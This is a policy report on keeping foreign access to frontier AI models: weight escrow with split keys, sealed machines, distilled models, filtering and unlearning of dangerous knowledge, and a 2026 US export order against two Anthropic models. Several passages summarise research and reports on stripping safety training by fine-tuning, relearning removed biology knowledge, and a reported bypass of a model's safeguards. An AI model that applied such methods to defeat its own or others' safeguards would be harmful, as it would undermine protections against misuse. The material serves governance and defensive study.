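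Releasing weights is riskier than releasing uranium because a recipient can copy weights without leaving a trace, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and a reactor uses it up. The fuel bank's customer must pay to restock the bank and must not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without permission. A contract could forbid a recipient from passing on weights or training them for dangerous uses, but inspectors would find compliance much harder to check.

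The bank also took a long time to set up. The IAEA decided to create it in December 2010 (Dalton, 2019, *First LEU Delivery Expected Within Several Weeks, Says IAEA*), but the first uranium did not arrive until autumn 2019, after a four-week journey from France through Russia to Kazakhstan (World Nuclear News, *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*). The bank needed donors, who pledged about $125 million and up to €25 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An escrow for weights would need no trains or storage cylinders, but negotiating who qualifies could take just as long.

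### Splitting the key among several states

The supplier can encrypt the weights and divide the key among several states, because a single custodian could give in to pressure, lose the key or sell it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), a paper on dividing goods fairly without revealing what each person wants, describes its general form. Each of *n* parties gets a share of the secret (here, the key), any *t* of them can reconstruct it, and *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

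A small example with five states, any three of which can recover the key, shows how this works. The key is the number 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The supplier picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*²

It then gives each state the value of *f* at a different point:

| State | Calculation | Share (modulo 17) |
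|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 20 = 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 45 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 80 = 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 125 = 147 | 11 |

The key is *f*(0), the value at the point that no state received. States 1, 2 and 3 can find it by calculating 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 make the *x* terms cancel, since 3·1 − 3·2 + 3 = 0, and the *x*² terms cancel too, since 3·1 − 3·4 + 9 = 0. Only the constant remains:

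3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7

Other groups of three use different multipliers. For example, states 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10·10 − 15·14 + 6·11 = −44, then add 51 (three times 17) to get 7 again.

Two states can't learn anything about the key by combining their shares. States 1 and 2 can work out that the key equals the third state's share minus 3, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possibility gives a different key, so all seventeen keys remain equally likely.

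A real key has 256 binary digits and needs a much larger prime than 17, but each share is only about 32 bytes long. A diplomat could carry it on a card or read it out over the phone. The encrypted weights, which may take up terabytes, could already be in the recipient's building, so a release would work even if the recipient had lost its undersea cables.

The states would have to check their shares in advance, because a dishonest supplier could hand out shares that do not reconstruct the key. A variant called verifiable secret sharing lets each holder confirm that its share is consistent with the others without revealing its own. A rehearsal with a test key would show whether the officials can find their cards.

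### Collusion and deadlock

If opening the deposit takes three of five states, any three can collude to open it early, and any three can keep it shut by refusing. In general, if opening takes *t* of *n* holders, blocking takes *n* − *t* + 1. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so a higher threshold protects the supplier against early opening but makes it easier to block the recipient's access. Making both collusion and obstruction harder requires more holders.

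One workable arrangement gives one share to the supplier's government, one to the recipient and three to neutral states. The recipient needs two of the neutral states to open the deposit, and the supplier's government needs two of them to block it, so the neutral majority decides. If the supplier's government uses export law to forbid a release, three holders outside its jurisdiction could still act. But that government could punish the company or the neutral states afterwards unless it had agreed to the terms in advance. In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

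If each of the five holders had an independent 80 per cent chance of cooperating when asked, at least three would cooperate 94 per cent of the time. If four were needed, the chance would fall to 74 per cent. However, holders are unlikely to act independently when the same powerful country can threaten all of them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers a split key for identifying the owners of AI agents in China, similarly says that if the state appoints all the holders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". It also warns that a missing quorum can block a legitimate request.

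*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make its promises about powerful AI believable. One of its ideas is for the country to deposit money, assets or chips abroad, which it would lose if it broke its word. The paper finds it hard to say when the deposit should be returned. Weights avoid this problem because the supplier can keep using the original, so the copy can stay in escrow indefinitely.

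A custodian can punish a cheating depositor by destroying its money or chips, but destroying a copy of the weights would not hurt the supplier. To punish the supplier, the custodian has to release the weights, which may also harm the custodian's own country if the model is dangerous. The threat is therefore least believable for the most capable models, which are also the ones recipients most want insured.

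### Keeping control after release

An ordinary release is permanent because anyone with the key can decrypt and copy the weights. Threshold cryptography, which *Thetacrypt* (2025) implements as a service, lets the holders of a divided key use it without reassembling it. Each holder does part of the decryption, and a computer combines the results. NIST is working on standards for such methods. Even with these methods, whoever controls the computer that holds the decrypted weights can keep them.

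The holders could therefore release the weights only into a sealed machine. Each would check the machine's attestation and send its share of the key in a form that only that machine could read. The machine would assemble the key in protected memory and delete it after, say, 90 days, when three holders would have to send their shares again. The holders, rather than the supplier, could then revoke access. Such a temporary release would have suited a short dispute like the one in June.

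The machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds the same weakness in schemes that encrypt weights so that only chosen chips can run them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware custody of weights as a possible basis for commitments between states, but an incomplete solution. A supplier that expects the recipient to attack the machine in a laboratory should treat the release as permanent, even if the machine is sealed.

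The holders could also divide the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes "model splitting", in which each party has a different part of the weights and the model runs only if they all take part. In one version, a monitored data centre runs a small but essential part of the model, such as a single layer, and the recipient's own machines run the rest. A thief in the recipient's building could not copy the missing layer, but might train a replacement for much less than the cost of a new model. The recipient also needs a network connection for every word the model produces, so this would not help during a blockade.

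### Proposals for jointly held models

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed plan for a jointly held key in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He imagines a group of countries jointly building AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members in his draft treaty are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project.

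Decryption would need six of the nine members, so any four could block it. Releasing weights would also need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent, enough for a veto. Yet six other members could decrypt the weights without it, lawfully or not. An American government would probably notice this and demand a share that the others could not do without, which would bring back the problem the split was meant to solve. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

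His plan protects the members from one another but offers outsiders much less. Countries that stay out but agree to stop training frontier models would get restricted API access and a share of the profits, but no claim on the weights. If they wanted an escrow with neutral custodians, they would have to negotiate for it separately.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests handing over the weights from the start. An American-led project with allies would train the model and could then send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. An international agency would monitor the licensees for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, much as the IAEA monitors power stations that receive enriched uranium. Members would not have to wait for a crisis to receive the weights,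 but the project would have to trust every licensee from the first day.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes joint keys as a way to slow AI down. The chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could deploy the model elsewhere until an oversight body, or several parties together, supplied the key. The lab that trained the model could still misuse it internally. Uppsala University (2026) instead favours a partnership whose members build their own models, which would guarantee them access and give them a say in how the models develop. The members would need escrow only to protect themselves from one another.

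### What the recipient would have after a release

The deposited model stops improving on the day of the break. This matters little to a tax office, since a model that sorted its letters well in June will sort them equally well in December, but it matters a great deal for defending computer networks. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported how well public models could carry out a mock attack on a company's network. According to the University of Surrey, the best of them went from making almost no progress to finishing over half of the steps in eighteen months. A defender still using a model from the start of that period would have faced attackers with far better ones by the end.

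The recipient also needs computers. A model the size of Inkling, with almost two terabytes of weights, would fill most of the memory of two servers like the one Google specifies for Gemini, and a national service would need many such pairs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that American companies control about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If a government planned to rent machines after a break with Washington, most of those available might also be controlled by American companies.

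The recipient would do better to buy the machines first and run open-weight models on them until it needed the escrowed weights. A poorer state could share a data centre in a neutral country, similar to the chips that *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes the United States place abroad. The supplier would normally use the chips remotely, and the host country would turn them over to the recipient when the custodians released the key.

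## What does a recipient get, and keep, with a distilled model?

A state that receives a distilled model holds the weights, so it can keep using and changing the model after a break with the supplier. The model is usually weaker than the original, especially on long and unfamiliar tasks. The supplier can influence what the model knows before handing it over, but has little control afterwards.

### How a small model learns from a large one

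A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. In distillation, a large model called the teacher produces these probabilities for a lot of text, and the supplier trains a small model, the student, to match them.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They saw that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are also informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a model may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The student model can learn from these numbers which things resemble each other, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

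Training repeats four steps over a large body of text:

1. The teacher reads a passage and gives its probabilities for the next token.
2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own.
3. The training program calculates how far apart the two sets are.
4. It adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring them closer.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for word *w* and *Q*(*w*) is the student's, then

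*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) ln [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)]

where Σ means adding up over all the words. Suppose the passage is "The minister signed the" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Teacher, *P* | Student, *Q* | *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| treaty | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| letter | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| cheque | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

If training moves the student to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the divergence falls to 0.001. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

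"Distillation" also means training a student on text generated by the teacher. The training data then contains only the word the teacher produced, say "treaty", and the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. Training raises the probability of "treaty" and lowers the other two equally, although the teacher gives "letter" twice the probability of "cheque". The student can still learn such differences from many examples, but slowly. Estimating the 10 per cent for "cheque" to within about one percentage point would take about 900 samples of the same sentence. A supplier distilling its own model has all the probabilities, whereas an API customer usually sees only the text.

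When the teacher is almost certain of its answer, the small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the model's raw scores, *z*, by a "temperature" *T* before turning them into probabilities:

*q*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same temperature, then goes back to a temperature of 1 for ordinary use.

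In tests of distillation, a large network for reading handwritten digits made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

### How much ability is lost

A small network can read digits nearly as well as a large one because the task is narrow. A frontier language model does thousands of different things, and a smaller model has less capacity for them. Nobody has published test scores for a frontier model distilled for a foreign government, so the closest evidence comes from the small and open-weight models already available.

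The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into a single index, which it revised in October 2026. The lower scores in this table come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

| Model | Weights in late October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 |
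| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Released | 32 |

Haiku, Anthropic's small model, scores 22 points below Opus. That gap gives a rough idea of what a state might lose by taking a supplier's small model instead of its large one, though Haiku may not be a distilled version of Opus.

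According to Artificial Analysis, the revision of its index widened the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although nobody outside Moonshot could download it yet. Among models whose weights were already out, the gap was 26 points. The new index relies much more on private questions, which a developer cannot have trained on, and on multi-step tasks. Because both changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the wider gap.

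*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analysed 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, equal to 8 points on its index, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The American government's testing centre judged DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. A ministry's own work resembles a private test more than a public one, so the longer estimates are safer for planning.

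The loss varies greatly by task. Gemini 4 Argon is 18 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the whole index, but it scored 25.7 per cent to Flash's 28 on a test of whether the maintainers of real open-source projects would accept a model's changes. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports equally uneven results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June it answered 89 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly and was level with GPT-5.5 on a test of professional work, but it scored only 27 per cent on a simulated banking task and 21 per cent on research-level physics. Those last two tests are hard for every model, so a gap with the frontier doesn't fully explain the low scores.

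Small differences in accuracy between a teacher model and its distilled student grow larger on long tasks. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and the student 99 per cent, and that one mistake ruins the result. On a five-step task, the teacher succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time and the student 95 per cent, a difference a user would hardly notice. On a hundred-step task, the figures are 90 and 37 per cent. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but a state should still test a distilled model on whole jobs instead of single questions.

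Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take over more repetitive automation, while closed developers may keep a lead by training on live feedback from their users. The newsletter has also argued that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in ["perpetual catch-up"](#). The problem is worse for a distilled model, because it can learn from its teacher only what the teacher can already do.

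### What a state can already download

A supplier that offers a distilled model has to compete with models that anyone can download for free. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. At four bits per parameter, the larger one takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single AI chip. Chinese models have since overtaken them.

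The Chinese models are strong, but not all of them are small. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, so it needs little compute for its size. The machine still has to store the rest. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on a server with eight H200 chips, like the one Google specifies for Gemini. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need more than one such server even at half a byte per parameter. A government with a few modest machines may therefore find a good small model more useful than a better large one.

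Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The article is from Chinese state media and presents the models as a way for less developed nations to catch up, but the figure comes from Hugging Face's own data.

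Owning a copy also protects a state from its supplier's shortages. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot released the weights later that month, anyone with enough chips could run the model without waiting.

A recipient of open weights does not get the data or methods used to train them. ORF Middle East warns that the model may contain biases, security weaknesses or deliberate backdoors that the recipient cannot find. A supplier distilling a model for a particular state could improve on this by letting the state inspect the training text. The supplier could also train the model on text in the state's language and from its ministries, which would make it more useful there than its general score suggests.

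### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20. A model that never learned a dangerous subject is harder to misuse, because someone would first have to teach it that subject.

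O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology removed. They drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the collection. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

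The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens about it. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally weaken refusals, did not restore the knowledge either.

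Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could cheaply train for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the set they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A state could easily pay that, but a state whose scientists can write training material on biological weapons has less need of a model that knows the subject. Filtering is therefore most useful against small groups, thieves and officials acting alone.

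Filtering also fails when the user supplies the knowledge, because the filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The same weakness has a benign use: a public health institute could give a filtered model papers on a virus and ask about them, without that knowledge being in the weights.

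Removing whole documents is imprecise because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in compute.

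On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but no worse in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as an ordinary model, so a supplier can use filtering and refusal training together. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but those models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge.

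Any filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Shilov and Cloud's method reserves a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as dangerous changes only those weights, and dangerous text that the labelling missed tends to change them too. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

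They used this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and the model kept more of its general ability for the same amount of forgetting. The method needed about 6 per cent more computing. It might suit international sharing particularly well, because the supplier could train one model, keep the complete version at home and hand over a version with the reserved part deleted.

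These experiments used models at least a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.2, and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The results are encouraging for biology, where the precise facts that matter come from fairly few documents. Hacking ability is probably harder to leave out because it draws on ordinary programming skill. Leaving it out may also matter less, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, already has serious offensive hacking ability.

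### Cleaning the teacher before distilling it

A supplier can't change the text it used to train a finished frontier model, but distillation requires it to train a student model, which gives it another chance to leave something out.

A student model may still learn about a subject that was left out of its training text. Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from a student's training data before distilling their network. After they corrected a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Virology is far more complicated than handwriting, so the effect may be weaker there, but a teacher trained on a subject could still pass on traces of it.

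The alternative is to suppress the subject in the teacher first, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning by itself is easy to undo, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it is much harder to undo if distillation follows. They trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and then trained a new student from random weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities, using the divergence described above.

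When the researchers retrained the student on Korean for up to 500 steps, it learned much more slowly than its teacher did. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar but less consistent results with a model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Another of their experiments helps explain this. They trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, whereas a new student trained to imitate the same model did not. Evidently, the bilingual model still had Korean somewhere in its weights. A new student copies only what the teacher does, so it does not inherit abilities that the teacher no longer shows.

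Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α destroys more of the old model, so the removal is more durable but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing that retraining took.

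The results were less clear on a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small open models, the method made weapons-related knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they repaired the model with only a tiny fraction of the text it was first trained on. Their attacks were also much shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues tried. A supplier relying on this method should run attacks of at least that length on the student before sharing it.

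### Why nobody can recall it

A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. If the supplier asked for it back, the recipient could delete one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says no method exists for a ["wholesale rollback"](#) of all copies of published weights. A private handover to one government begins with fewer copies, but the supplier has no better way of counting them.

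The licence is the supplier's remaining means of control. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A developer can choose stricter terms for its next model, but they would not apply to copies already released under the MIT licence. A supplier negotiating with a state can ask for stricter terms from the start. The licence could limit the model to government work, forbid the recipient from passing it on or removing its safeguards, require reports of serious misuse, and end if the recipient breaks its terms.

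Such terms work best on companies. A firm that sold a service based on a leaked or misused copy would risk a lawsuit, and its customers might not want to share that risk. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised product liability law can also make those who deploy a modified model responsible for harm it causes. But he finds that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. A criminal who obtains a stolen copy never signed the licence. An intelligence service that breaks a licence in secret has no customers to lose, and a foreign court would struggle to enforce a judgment against its government.

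The supplier could put a hidden fingerprint in each recipient's copy so that it could trace a leak. This might deter carelessness, though further training could weaken the fingerprint. The threat to withhold later models gives the supplier more leverage than the fingerprint does, as with a sealed machine.

A recipient can reduce this dependence by asking for the student's training text and test questions as well as its weights. It could then distil a successor itself, using a newer open-weight model as the teacher if that model's licence allows it.

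### Distillation without permission

API access also leaks capability, because customers can train their own models on the answers they collect. For many purposes, the text of those answers alone is enough for this training.

In *Cut Off*, a commentary on the events of spring 2026, Leicht writes that multiple reports attribute part of the success of developers such as DeepSeek to distillation. He thinks leading developers cannot tolerate it for long, because they would have only about six months to earn back the cost of a model before somebody copied it. He expects them to check customers' identities more strictly, offer less by default and attach geopolitical conditions to access, whether or not governments require it. Some employees of the leading developers have argued that better usage policies and monitoring would solve the problem.

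In spring 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Mythos, one of the most capable models, from about 50 organisations to 120, according to ORF Middle East. The White House cited national security and a shortage of computing power, not distillation, but a government worried about copying could restrict access in the same way.

Stricter rules would also affect honest customers. A ministry that translates its whole archive through an API sends an enormous number of requests and keeps all the answers, which may look to the supplier much like an attempt to copy the model. The translated archive would also be a usable training set, whatever the ministry intended. A supplier that sells API access to a state could settle this in the contract by stating which answers the state may use for training and how capable the resulting model may be.

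## How fast can access be withdrawn, and what remains afterwards?

A supplier can shut down an API or a connected sealed machine within hours. It may have to wait until an air-gapped machine needs a new key before shutting it down, and it can never shut down a model whose weights the recipient holds. In every case the recipient keeps its own training data, the skills of its staff and the work the model has already done. The clearest example of a withdrawal so far is the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

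### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),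 a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The letter did not describe the danger, but officials and their allies soon gave their reasons publicly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours",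 according to Politico, as cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The technique at issue was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". When it later tested the same task on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack in the report.

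Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also told the government in an open letter that the company's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the technique itself. Officials still had reason to be cautious, because by Anthropic's own account Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

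The order needed few approvals. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed it and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the controls ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, in a second letter, it allowed a group of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

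Fable came back with a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. A state that had built a tool on Fable in its first three days would have had to retest it in July.

Anthropic also had to promise to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

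The end of the legal ban did not restore everyone's access. On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. That same month OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, at the government's request but without a public order. Foreign states can therefore lose access to a new model, or wait longer for it, even when no export control is in force.

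### Reactions abroad

Two days after the order, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

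IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* makes a more precise criticism: the order sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It applied to a French hospital's security team but not to an American cybercriminal, although he lost access along with everybody else.

It is harder to say how much the order changed governments' plans. The European Union had announced its "tech sovereignty" measures earlier in June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency replaced the American firm Palantir with a French one that month, but that decision concerned data-processing software. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK planned a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The order made the case for such projects much stronger, even where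 it did not start them.

### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal grounds cited in the June letter were a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

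Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous answers it can produce, and any use of the running model. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but API customers never receive them. Answers might count as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyber-attacks, but that would hardly justify blocking every answer to every foreigner.

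Use of the running model is the hardest to fit under existing export controls. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

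Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign developers could distil a model from its answers, so access may eventually give away part of the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to the export rules for software, which restrict showing foreigners in the United States a program's source code (the version people write) but not its object code (the version computers run), even though an engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source.

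An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, so doubts about its legality would not have helped a foreign state in the short term.

If a supplier sends weights abroad by shipping a sealed machine, depositing them with foreign custodians or handing over a distilled model, the technology itself crosses the border, and Commerce would have a much easier case for requiring a licence. These options are also the hardest to switch off afterwards, so a careful government will want to settle its conditions before the weights leave.

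### From controls on weights to controls on rented chips

The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the US export-control list for the first time on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It covered the weights of powerful closed models and set worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

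That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when Commerce removed most of it, including the entry for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A developer shipping weights to an allied ministry in December 2026 therefore faces no published licensing rule written for weights, but Commerce could impose a requirement by letter on the day of shipment. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models cause concern.

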